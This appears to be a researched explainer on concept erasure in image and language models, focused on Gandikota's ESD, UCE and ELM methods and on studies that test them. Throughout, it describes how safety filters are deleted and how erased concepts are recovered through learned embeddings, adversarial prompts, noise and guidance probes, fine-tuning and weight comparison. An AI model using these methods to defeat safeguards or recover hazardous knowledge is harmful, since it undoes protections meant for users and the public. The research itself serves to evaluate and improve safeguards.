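# Rohit Gandikota on whether concept erasure is robust enough for AI safety

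## Why Gandikota erases concepts in the weights instead of filtering outputs

Concept erasure means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer produces, or no longer knows, a chosen concept. The concept might be a painter's style, nudity, a trademarked character or the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Developers want to do this because they train large models on vast amounts of internet data and often learn only afterwards what the models can produce.

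Rohit Gandikota is a doctoral student in David Bau's group at Northeastern University who works on understanding and controlling generative AI systems. With co-authors, he has built methods for erasing concepts from image and language models and tested how robust such methods are.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does. Training sets them through many small adjustments, each of which reduces the model's error on some examples. Fine-tuning applies the same process to a finished model for a much shorter time. After an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and change it as they please.

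A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, a network predicts the noise from the current image and the prompt, and the program subtracts some of it. Most of the work in this section uses Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model with three parts: a text encoder that converts the prompt into numbers, a network called the U-Net that predicts the noise, and a decoder that produces the final pixels. The prompt enters the U-Net through layers called cross-attention.

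Erasure can have two results that look alike from the outside. Output suppression stops the model from showing the concept in ordinary use but leaves the knowledge in place, while knowledge removal leaves nothing that any test can recover. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which Bau co-authored, draws a similar distinction but uses "removal" more narrowly, to mean taking particular items out of the training data and training a new model without them. In that sense nobody can remove "Spiderman", because the concept is a pattern spread over many examples. Even a model never trained on a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something like him.

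### The case against filters, steering and retraining

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checked each finished picture and censored any that triggered it. The filter is separate code that runs after the model, so someone who has the code and the weights can delete it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Gandikota's first erasure method, cites an August 2022 tutorial on doing this, with "in 5 seconds" in its title.

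Steering during generation has the same weakness. Safe Latent Diffusion, the leading method of this kind in 2023, steers each image away from unsafe concepts as it forms. Negative prompts, a technique from the user community, do much the same with words the user supplies. Both leave the weights unchanged, so a user can run the model without them.

Retraining on filtered data avoids this objection because it produces different weights. Gandikota and his co-authors object to the computation it requires and to its results. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes the main attempt. The developers used a classifier to screen out explicit pornography from LAION-5B, a public collection of some five billion images, and trained a new model from scratch on a subset of what was left. The 2023 paper reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor).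 That figure seems to belong to version 1, since CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* gives 150,000 hours for that version, while the version 2 card lists 200,000 (under a heading left over from version 1). Either figure is far too much computation to repeat each time somebody discovers a new problem.

The retrained model also still produced images that the filtering was meant to prevent. Gandikota and colleagues ran both versions on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The two versions also use different text encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but it shows that about half the problem remained after an expensive retraining. Users also complained that the filtering had made the pictures worse, but retraining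 costs so much that hardly anyone can run the controlled experiments needed to check.

Gandikota has not changed his mind about erasing concepts in the weights. In a lab talk on 10 April 2026 (transcript posted by Bau Lab, 2026), he compared an unwanted concept to a gold coin hidden on a beach. Retraining the model would be like rebuilding the entire beach without the coin, which he called "almost silly". He would rather search with a metal detector and dig until it stops beeping.

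The objection to filters and steering applies only to open models. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, the filter runs there too, so users can try to evade it but can't remove it.

### How ESD edits the weights

The method in the 2023 paper, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs no pictures, just the name of the concept. The editor makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. Each round of training goes as follows:

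1. The copy in training receives the concept's name as its prompt and partly denoises a random image.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that half-finished image twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
3. The two predictions combine into a target, and a small adjustment moves the edited copy's own prediction, for the concept's name, towards it.

The target is

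ε(x,t) − η[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)]

Here x is the half-finished image, t is the denoising step and c is the concept's name. ε(x,t) is the frozen copy's noise prediction with an empty prompt, and ε(x,c,t) is its prediction with the concept's name as the prompt. The editor chooses η (eta), which sets the strength of the erasure. The process takes 1,000 rounds, each on one image.

The term in brackets is the difference between the model's prediction with the concept's name and its prediction without it. When Gandikota and his co-authors turned this difference into a picture, they could see the concept's style or pattern in it. Ordinary image generation adds a multiple of the difference (7.5 times, in some of their tests) so that the picture matches the prompt more closely. ESD subtracts it instead, and trains the model's weights to produce the result. At η = 0, the edited copy would treat "Van Gogh"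 like an empty prompt, and at η = 1 its prediction moves as far away from Van Gogh as the original prediction moved towards him.

By Bayes' rule, the bracket corresponds to the direction that would raise the probability a classifier assigns to the image showing c. Training towards the target therefore aims to produce a model that, when prompted with c, generates images with probability proportional to p(x) / p(c|x)^η. Here p(x) is the original model's probability of producing image x with no prompt, and p(c|x) is the probability that x shows the concept. The more an image looks like the concept, the rarer it becomes, and a larger η strengthens this effect.

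The effect depends on which weights the editor trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, so it erases a concept mainly when the prompt refers to it. ESD-u trains all the other layers of the U-Net. Those layers help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car", so ESD-u erases more broadly. Gandikota and his co-authors recommend ESD-x for artists' styles because, when they erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other painters' styles also lost some of their character. They recommend ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity.

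ESD-x does affect prompts somewhat beyond the exact words erased. In one test they erased five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", then prompted for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They took this as a sign that the method responds to meaning and does not overfit to particular words. That seems fair, though the edited models still drew the tower nearly half as often as the original.

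Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) then eliminated the training in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. Their method, UCE, changes only two kinds of matrix in the cross-attention layers, the ones that convert the encoded prompt into the "keys" and "values" used by the image layers. Because each matrix W is a linear map, its new values can be calculated directly. Each concept to be erased, cᵢ, gets a substitute c*, and the new matrix should send cᵢ to wherever the old one sent c*. For instance, the name of the artist Kelly McKernan goes to "art", and "nudity" goes to the empty prompt. For each concept to be kept, cⱼ, the output should stay the same. The best W minimises Σ‖Wcᵢ − W_old c*‖² + Σ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖², and an exact formula gives it in under a minute. UCE could erase 100 artists at once with little damage to image quality, but erasing 500 made the model's images worse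 in general. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline, and Gandikota (2025) announced an extension to video models that makes an edit in about a second.

### What the 2023 experiments found

On the I2P prompts, ESD-u at η = 1 cut the number of images with detected nudity from 796 to 134, a drop of 83%. Its thousand small updates reduced nudity more than a full retraining did. The 83% figure may be too high, however. When Gandikota and colleagues measured ESD-u again for the UCE paper, with the same prompts and detector, they got a drop of 64% (compared with 49% for UCE).

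ESD's lead over steering is less clear. ESD-u beat Safe Latent Diffusion on the nudity detector. In a second comparison, a broader classifier flagged 35% of the original model's images for I2P's sexual prompts as inappropriate. ESD-u at η = 1 reduced this to 16%, while Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to 14% on its medium setting and 6% on its strongest, though the strongest setting reduced image quality more. Steering could suppress about as much as erasure did, so the case for ESD depends heavily on the claim that users cannot undo it.

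The results for artists' styles came from 13 participants, who looked at five real works by an artist and then rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same person. Genuine works averaged 3.85 and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. After ESD-x had erased the artist, the average for imitations fell to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for negative prompts.

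Whole classes of object were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased, generated 500 images per class and counted how often a standard image classifier recognised the object. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. It fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for the French horn, but only from 73.8% to 54.2% for "church", where the edited model had removed the crosses but kept the buildings. Recognition of the classes that were not erased also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

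That second number matters as much as the first. Gandikota said in his 2026 talk that he could randomise the entire network and still say he had removed everything. Raising η causes a milder version of the same problem, because erasure and damage increase together. At η = 1, ESD-u erased 83% of nudity and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 3, it erased 88% and reduced accuracy by 14%. At η = 10, it erased 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%.

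UCE did better on both counts in the object test, with 2.6% accuracy on the erased class and 79.8% on the others. This is a reason to be suspicious of the test. UCE redirects what the prompt refers to and does not change the layers that form the image, so whatever those layers hold about French horns is still there. Since such an edit can score close to perfect when the prompts name each object, the test measures output suppression and provides little evidence of knowledge removal.

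### The claim that erasure cannot be undone

Gandikota and his co-authors made significantly different claims about how permanent ESD is. In the abstract, they wrote that it removes concepts permanently, "so it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the introduction, they wrote that erasure "cannot be easily circumvented", and a page later they called the method "difficult to circumvent". The project's web page describes it as "not easy to circumvent", but also uses the word "permanently". They kept the absolute claim in the abstract published in October 2023 at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference. The UCE paper is more careful and describes removing knowledge from weights as "more difficult-to-circumvent" than a filter.

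"Cannot" and "not easily" are claims that need different evidence, and the 2023 experiments provide neither. They all tested the edited model with ordinary text prompts. Nobody fine-tuned the model to bring a concept back or used the weights to search for an input that would produce it. Access to the weights makes both possible, and that access is the whole reason for preferring erasure to a filter.

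Such an attack would have used a known technique. The ESD paper notes, in its review of earlier work, that a handful of images is enough to teach a diffusion model a new subject. Someone with an erased model and a few Van Gogh reproductions could have tried to reteach the style the same way. The small amount of training ESD needs is also a reason for doubt, because if 1,000 small updates can put a style out of reach, a similar number might well bring it back. The training target doesn't prevent this, since it constrains only what the edited copy predicts when the prompt names the concept, not what the weights can still produce by other means.

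The 2023 argument shows that a safeguard outside the weights fails once users have the weights. A safeguard inside the weights may fail too, because those users can also edit the weights. Other researchers soon recovered supposedly erased concepts, as *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reports. By December 2025, Gandikota himself was writing that the methods he had helped to test "simply hide" what they are meant to erase.

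## Whether erased image models lose a concept or only avoid it

Researchers outside Gandikota's group tested the claim that erasure is permanent in the same year. Minh Pham and four colleagues at New York University attacked all seven methods they could find for keeping a concept out of Stable Diffusion's images, including ESD, UCE, Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts. They recovered concepts from all seven and concluded in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* that erasing a concept after training gives "a false sense of security".

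Their attack changes the input and leaves the weights alone. A text encoder begins by replacing each word of the prompt with an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the word. An attacker can invent a new word and search for an embedding that makes the erased model draw the concept. The search needs a few example pictures. The program adds noise to one of them, has the erased model predict that noise with the invented word in the prompt, and adjusts the embedding to reduce the error. It is looking for

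v* = argmin_v E‖ε − ε_θ(x, c_v, t)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the erased model's prediction, x is the noisy picture, t is the denoising step and c_v is the prompt containing the invented word, whose embedding is v. Other researchers had devised this technique, called Textual Inversion, to give models new subjects to draw. Pham and colleagues used six pictures for an artist's style or 30 for an object, and adjusted the embedding 1,000 times. They did not let their attacker fine-tune the model, because they considered that a trivial way to bring a concept back.

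Erasure worked when the prompt named the concept. A classifier recognised the erased object in 0.2% of ESD's images and 2.9% of UCE's, compared with 77.9% for the original model. With learned embeddings, those rates rose to 60.1% for ESD and 59.4% for UCE. Some objects were much easier to recover than others. With UCE, the rate for the French horn rose from 0.4% to 99.4%, but the rate for the golf ball rose only from 0.2% to 18.6%. For artists' styles, 50 people rated the images on the five-point scale from the ESD paper, and the average rating across the seven methods rose from 1.31 to 3.85 with learned embeddings.

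The example pictures might have taught the model the concept again, and then the attack would not show what erasure had left behind. Pham and colleagues ran two controls for this. They compared concepts well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts probably absent from it. They also trained two small models from scratch on handwritten digits and withheld one digit from the second model. In both controls, Textual Inversion worked considerably worse for concepts the model had not learned. The embeddings found on erased models also made the original model draw the concept. Pham and colleagues inferred that erasure had acted as a kind of input filter, which blocked the concept's usual name while other inputs could still produce the concept.

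Pham and colleagues defeated ESD and UCE, which edit the model's weights, with ordinary Textual Inversion. It failed against negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steer generation, so they had to write modified versions for those. The weight-editing methods therefore took less work to break than the steering methods they were meant to improve on, although anyone with the weights can still switch steering off.

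### Avoidance and destruction

Three of the five, Pham, Niv Cohen and Chinmay Hegde, then joined Gandikota, Bau and two others to study what erasure does inside a model. They tested methods that included Gandikota's own. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) proposes two accounts of how erasure works. In guidance-based avoidance, the method steers generation away from the concept and may leave the knowledge intact. In destruction-based removal, the method lowers the likelihood of the concept itself, whatever the prompt.

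By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model produces picture x for a prompt c is proportional to p(x) × p(c|x). Avoidance interferes with p(c|x), the link to the prompt, while destruction lowers p(x) for every picture that shows the concept. ESD's formula, p(x) / p(c|x)^η, leaves p(x) unchanged, so in theory ESD produces avoidance. Pham and colleagues had already suggested in an appendix that existing methods made the concept unlikely only for certain prompts. They thought that lowering p(x) directly would be more robust, but that the calculation was impossible in practice.

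The two accounts predict different test results. If a method only redirects the prompt, the concept should return whenever something other than the usual prompt leads the model to it, such as an unusual input or a half-finished picture. Other concepts should be mostly unaffected. The erased name should produce widely varied pictures, since it is no longer tied to a specific concept.

If a method has made the concept itself unlikely, the other routes should fail too. The prompt still steers the model towards the concept, so the model should consistently produce something similar that it can still draw. In an earlier workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and the same five colleagues called these substitutes "memory sinks". They found that the original model could already draw them, so erasure hadn't created them.

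### Looking for a concept by other routes

Lu and colleagues began with optimised inputs, using Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for a prompt that brings the concept back. Both methods adjust the input repeatedly, and their success depends partly on how well the search goes.

Visual context can also bring out an erased concept, without such a search. In inpainting, the erased model receives a picture of the concept with the middle blanked out and has to fill the gap. In diffusion completion, the original model runs the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. If the erased model only avoids the concept's name, it may still finish an image of, for example, a church that the original model started.

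Another probe changes how much noise is added during generation. Some samplers, the programs that generate images, only remove noise at each step, while others also add a little random noise back. Lu and colleagues add back more than usual, so that generation varies more and may reach a region where the model still draws the concept. They also sketch a proof that the concept has a probability above zero of appearing. But the proof assumes that some knowledge remains, and a probability above zero could mean one image in a billion, so the measured rates matter more.

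For classifier guidance, the researchers trained a small network to detect whether a half-finished image contained the concept. At every step, the program changed the image slightly to raise the network's confidence that the concept was present. These changes steered the image towards the concept, which the prompt no longer did.

Finally, they prompted models with a concept's name at successively stronger stages of erasure to see what replaced it. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, Van Gogh's style faded gradually. With ESD, various other images abruptly replaced it. Both patterns fit the predictions, but they show what a model generates in place of the concept, which is only indirect evidence of what it retains.

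### Results for seven methods

The study covered 13 concepts (ten kinds of object and three artists' styles), seven erasure methods and more than 100,000 images, all from versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, Lu and colleagues tested four other methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the model's error on pictures of the concept goes up.
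- Task Vector, which Pham, Cohen and Hegde had helped to devise, fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept better and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- RECE calculates embeddings that still lead to the concept and edits the cross-attention layers to block them.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that revive the concept and trains the model against them.

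In the preprint of the study, a classifier recognised the ten objects in these percentages of images:

| Method | Prompt names the concept | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after ten steps | Concepts not erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
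| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The final version, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, added classifier guidance. The classifier-guidance figures given here come from Papernotes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a machine-written summary of that version. The summary lists the same figures as the preprint for learned embeddings, UnlearnDiffAtk and concepts that were not erased.

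With plain prompts, all seven methods look successful, and UCE (4.4%) and gradient ascent (0.6%) differ little. With learned embeddings, gradient ascent stays at 0.6%, but UCE's rate rises to 71.2%, close to its 75.0% on objects that weren't erased, so the right input gets the UCE-edited model to draw the "erased" objects about as reliably as any others.

Too little training doesn't seem to explain the recovery. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for only 200 steps, where the 2023 paper used 1,000, but Pham and colleagues trained their ESD-u models for objects with the recommended settings and recovered even more (60.1%, compared with Lu and colleagues' 31.8%).

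For each prompt in the noise probe, Lu and colleagues made 24 images with different noise settings and kept the one that best matched the concept. This best-of-24 method recovered erased objects in 30.7% of cases for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, but only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. The preprint also reports that with DDPM, a standard sampler that adds an ordinary amount of noise, erased objects appeared in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. A user could therefore bring back an erased object by accident just by choosing a different sampler.

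Classifier guidance recovered 47.8% for ESD-x and 45.6% for UCE, and adding noise raised these to 73.3% and 75.6%. Guidance recovered only 3.7% for models erased with gradient ascent, which suggests that it depends heavily on what the model retains. The classifier could still supply some of what the model lacks, because it has learned what the concept looks like.

A method's result on one of these tests is a poor guide to its result on another. Learned embeddings recovered the concept in only 6.3% of STEREO's images, as one might expect from a method that trains against adversarial prompts. When the original model ran the first five steps, STEREO's rate was 3.2%, but when it ran the first ten, the rate was 21.2%. Task Vector resisted learned embeddings equally well (6.2%), but classifier guidance recovered the concept in 30.2% of images. Testing RECE with UnlearnDiffAtk alone would have given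 a rate of 7.2% and missed the 58.2% that learned embeddings could recover.

For inpainted pictures, the classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of cases for every method, including gradient ascent. Those figures are not evidence that the models recovered the concept, because the blank square covered only about a fifth of the picture and the rest still showed the object. Lu and colleagues also scored the filled-in square on its own, using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. Every method scored lower than the original model, but the scores varied by two or three points within each method, so most of the differences between methods are too small to interpret.

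Lu and colleagues concluded that most existing methods avoid a concept rather than remove it. That contradicts the 2023 abstract, which said that even a user with the weights could not circumvent ESD. Gandikota and Bau co-wrote both papers. None of the probes changes the model's weights, so an attacker doesn't even need to edit them, as an open-weight release would allow. The milder claim that erasure is "difficult to circumvent" is also doubtful, because the noise probe needs no training and no example pictures. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that, with the usual sampler, erasure mostly stops a concept from appearing when an ordinary prompt names it.

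### The cost of thorough erasure

The methods that were hardest to break also did the most damage to concepts that were not erased. Gradient ascent and STEREO reduced accuracy on those concepts to between 52% and 53%, and Task Vector reduced it to 60.4%, while the four methods that were easier to break all stayed above 70%. In 2023, Pham and colleagues had similarly noticed that the models that best resisted their attack sometimes produced visual artifacts or pictures that didn't match the prompt.

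General damage to the model does not seem to fully explain why gradient ascent resists recovery. The gradient ascent model's accuracy on other concepts is about 70% of UCE's. If gradient ascent had degraded all concepts equally, learned embeddings should still have recovered the erased objects in roughly half the images, but they did so in only 0.6%. So gradient ascent does something specific to its target, even though the damage spreads well beyond it.

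The developer may want some of that spread. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also weaken Edvard Munch's style, and note that nobody has settled what an ideal method would do. Current methods don't let developers control the spread that precisely.

Accuracy on a dozen other concepts is also a coarse measure of harm. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested erasure with prompts that combine objects with properties such as size, colour and material. They found damage to neighbouring concepts, prompts that evade the erasure, and "attribute leakage", in which a property meant for the erased object appears on something else. They argue that the usual measures miss all three, so a method that looks harmless by those measures, as UCE does at 75.0%, may still cause harm.

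### How much the two categories explain

The workshop paper presented avoidance and destruction as a fundamental dichotomy. In the longer study, Lu and colleagues say the distinction is not absolute, because Task Vector and STEREO behave differently under visual context than their resistance to optimised inputs would suggest. They also describe destruction more cautiously in the final abstract, as reducing the likelihood of the concept, "potentially removing it entirely".

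The results look more like a scale from shallow to deep suppression than two separate kinds of erasure. ESD-u is supposed to be an avoidance method, but learned embeddings recovered less than half as much of the erased concept from it as from ESD-x. The workshop paper treated poor inpainting as a sign of destruction, yet in the later results ESD-u inpainted slightly worse than gradient ascent did.

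The reasoning is also somewhat circular. Nobody can calculate p(x) for these models, so Lu and colleagues infer a method's mechanism from how it behaves under the probes, and then use the mechanism to explain that behaviour. The distinction is still useful because it gives a reason to expect that a method tested only with prompts will fail when the test changes, but it can't prove that any method removes a concept.

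A failed search cannot show that a model has lost a concept. If every probe fails on a gradient-ascent model, the knowledge may be gone, or the right probe may not exist yet. Task Vector, for example, would have looked close to removal before anyone tried classifier guidance. A successful search can show that the knowledge was still there, as when learned embeddings recover French horns from a UCE model and controls make it unlikely that the attack taught them to the model.

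In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) also tested erased models, working backwards from pictures of an erased concept to the random noise from which a model would generate them. For nine erasure methods and six concepts, they found starting points that led to high-quality images of the erased concept. These starting points were likely ones, of the sort that a model might draw at random in ordinary use. Their likelihood matters because such a search can find some starting noise for almost any picture, so its success alone would be weak evidence that a model kept the concept. The researchers suggest that complete erasure may be intractable.

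*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tests fine-tuning, an attack that both Pham's and Lu's studies left out. When the researchers fine-tuned models that had concepts erased with UCE and ESD, the concepts often reappeared with substantial visual fidelity after very little training. By itself, this is weaker evidence than the noise results that the models retained the concepts, because fine-tuning can also teach a model a new concept. But for someone deciding whether to publish the weights, it hardly matters whether an attacker recovers the concept or reteaches it, if either takes only a little training.

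An attacker may not need to know beforehand what the developer erased. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, compared the weights of edited models with the public originals and worked out from the changes which concepts the developer had targeted. Their program takes seconds, generates no images and works on both image and video models. Anyone who can run it already has the original model and could use that to draw the concept, but couldn't learn from the original alone what the developer wanted to hide. A developer who erased a few people's likenesses to protect their privacy could therefore disclose who those people were.

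## What the ELM criteria require of an erased language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. In October 2024, Gandikota, Feucht and two colleagues applied the idea behind ESD to these models in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. The paper introduced a method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), and a set of criteria for judging any method of this kind. Researchers usually call such methods "unlearning".

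### Three faults in earlier methods

The simplest way to make a language model forget a concept is gradient ascent, or training in reverse, on text about it. Little confines the damage to that concept, so the whole model deteriorates. A model with this fault fails the specificity criterion, which requires its other abilities to survive. Gandikota and his co-authors measure specificity with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores the quality of conversation out of ten.

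RMU, a method from the researchers who created the WMDP test, does less general damage. When text concerns a dangerous topic, RMU scrambles the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. The model then does badly on questions about the topic, but it also produces gibberish when a user brings the topic up. This violates seamlessness, the requirement that an erased model stay fluent on the erased subject. Fluency is measured by reverse perplexity, which is lower when a second language model assigns higher probability to the erased model's text. Lower scores therefore indicate more fluent text.

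WhoIsHarryPotter, a version of Llama-2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained to forget the Harry Potter books, writes fluently but still answers many multiple-choice questions about the books correctly. It therefore fails the innocence criterion, which requires that no trace of the knowledge remain. Gandikota and colleagues measure innocence with multiple-choice questions, mainly from WMDP, and with probes of the model's activations.

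The October 2024 version of the paper has only these three criteria. The July 2025 version adds robustness, tested with adversarial prompts, as a fourth. Gandikota and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS that year, but their project page still lists three goals. The addition fits awkwardly with the original definition of innocence, which the project page gives as the model "should not exhibit any traces of knowledge". Knowledge that an attack can bring out is surely a trace. Treating robustness separately in effect narrows innocence to the absence of knowledge that ordinary questions and probes can find.

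### How ELM changes the model's predictions

ELM uses the model's own idea of how an expert and a novice would write. Given a passage about bioweapons, the program obtains three sets of next-token probabilities from the original model: one for the passage alone, one with a prompt that presents the writer as an expert in bioweapons, and one with a prompt that presents the writer as a novice. It combines them into a target:

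P_target(token) ∝ P(token) × [P(token | novice prompt) / P(token | expert prompt)]^η

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As in ESD, η sets the strength of the erasure.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, a technical term with probability 0.6 and a vague word with probability 0.4. The expert prompt changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice prompt to 0.3 and 0.7. With η = 1, the technical term gets 0.6 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.225 and the vague word gets 0.4 × 0.7/0.2 = 1.4. After rescaling these values to sum to 1, the target is about 0.14 for the technical term and 0.86 for the vague word.

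By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the odds that a novice rather than an expert wrote the text, given the token. ESD used the same rule. The language model acts as the classifier, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate one to recognise dangerous text.

The paper uses η = 500, which makes the target far more extreme than in the example. If one token's novice-to-expert ratio is 1% higher than another's, its relative weight is multiplied by about 145, since 1.01^500 ≈ 145. The original probabilities then have little effect, and almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest ratio. That token needn't be a sensible next word, which may be part of the reason ELM needs separate training to stay fluent.

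Training freezes the original weights and adds pairs of small matrices to a few early layers (layers 4 to 7 in Zephyr-7B, the open-weight model used for most of the experiments). The matrices have rank 4, so each pair can shift a layer's computation in only four independent directions. This restriction protects the model's other abilities. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the layers without it, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell to 25.4%, about the level of guessing, but MMLU also fell from 58.5% to 45.2% and the MT-Bench score from 7.3 to 3.4.

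The training combines three objectives. The first makes the edited model match the target on text about the concept. The second makes it match the original model's predictions on harmless text. For the third, the original model generates replacement passages with the novice-for-expert adjustment applied, and the edited model learns to produce similar passages when prompted about the concept.

### Benchmark results

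The following figures come from the ELM paper. All are percentages except reverse perplexity, and guessing would score 25% on the WMDP and MMLU questions.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
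| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | RepNoise | 59.9 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama3-70B | None | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
| | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |

RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. On Zephyr-7B, it matched ELM at erasing biology knowledge but erased much less cybersecurity knowledge and lowered the MMLU score more.

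Gandikota and colleagues describe ELM's WMDP scores as near-random, which is fair for cybersecurity but a little generous for biology. The biology test has 1,273 questions, so a model that guessed every answer would rarely score more than two or three points away from 25%. ELM scored between 4.7 and 8.7 points above 25% in the table. Someone with ordinary knowledge of biology could rule out some of the wrong answers, so the excess may not be leftover knowledge of weapons.

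ELM's advantage over RMU depends on the model. On Zephyr-7B, RMU did about as well as ELM on innocence and slightly better on MMLU, so ELM did better only on fluency. For that comparison, Gandikota and colleagues used the RMU model its developers had released. For the other models, they chose RMU's settings themselves, and ELM's lead in erasure was much larger. Poor settings may explain some of that lead. The RMU version of Mistral-7B scored 27.1% on MMLU, so it had lost nearly all its general knowledge, and a developer would be unlikely to choose settings with that result.

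Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote more fluently about the erased topics after RMU than after ELM (3.0 against 7.4, where lower is better), and scored better than the original model. But RMU erased far less knowledge, which makes it easier for a model to stay fluent. After RMU, the model still answered 46.2% of biology questions correctly.

The researchers used three methods to erase knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B Chat. The original model answered 66.4% of the questions about the books correctly, compared with 58.6% after WhoIsHarryPotter, 51.0% after RMU and 38.3% after ELM. ELM also lowered the MMLU score the least, from 47.0% to 45.3%. All three edited models had reverse perplexities between 3.4 and 3.7, so they were similarly fluent. Gandikota and colleagues caution that a wider search of settings might have improved RMU's result.

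They also removed ELM's training objectives one at a time, using Zephyr-7B. Without the objective that protects other knowledge, the biology score fell to 24.3%, a stronger erasure than full ELM's, but MMLU fell to 23.6%, so the model became innocent only by losing its general knowledge too. Without the fluency objective, the biology score also fell slightly, to 27.6%, but reverse perplexity rose to 29.8, worse than RMU's. So at this size, ELM's fluency on erased topics comes from training the model in what to write instead. Larger models seem not to need that training, since Llama3-70B's reverse perplexity was 4.3 without the fluency objective and 4.8 with it.

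The same experiment exposes a weakness in how the paper measures seamlessness. When the researchers replaced both the erasing and the fluency targets with random ones, reverse perplexity was 9.5, better than the 11.0 for full ELM. But the sample output from that model only repeats the non-word "crefactor" with a rising number beside it. Reverse perplexity penalises jumbled words but not repetition, which is easy to predict, and it doesn't measure whether a fluent sentence is relevant to the question.

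### What the probes found inside the model

Low scores on questions aren't enough to establish innocence, because a model might compute the right answer internally without giving it. Gandikota and colleagues therefore ran a linear probe, the same test that RMU's developers had used. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to pick the correct answer to a WMDP question from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. If the classifier does much better than chance (25%), that layer carries information about the answer, even if the model answers wrongly.

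The probe did little better than guessing at every layer of the ELM model, in both biology and cybersecurity. It did better on RepNoise, especially on cybersecurity, so the RepNoise model had kept part of the knowledge. RMU passed as well as ELM did.

A second measurement did separate ELM from RMU. The researchers recorded the overall size of the activations at each layer as the models processed text on the erased topics. Both methods produced abnormal sizes in the early layers. ELM's activations returned to normal in the middle of the network, while RMU's stayed abnormal through every later layer. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that ELM disrupts the early stage, where the model would retrieve facts, and leaves intact the later stage, where it forms sentences. They hypothesize that RMU's lasting disturbance may explain its gibberish.

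### Whether passing the criteria means the knowledge is gone

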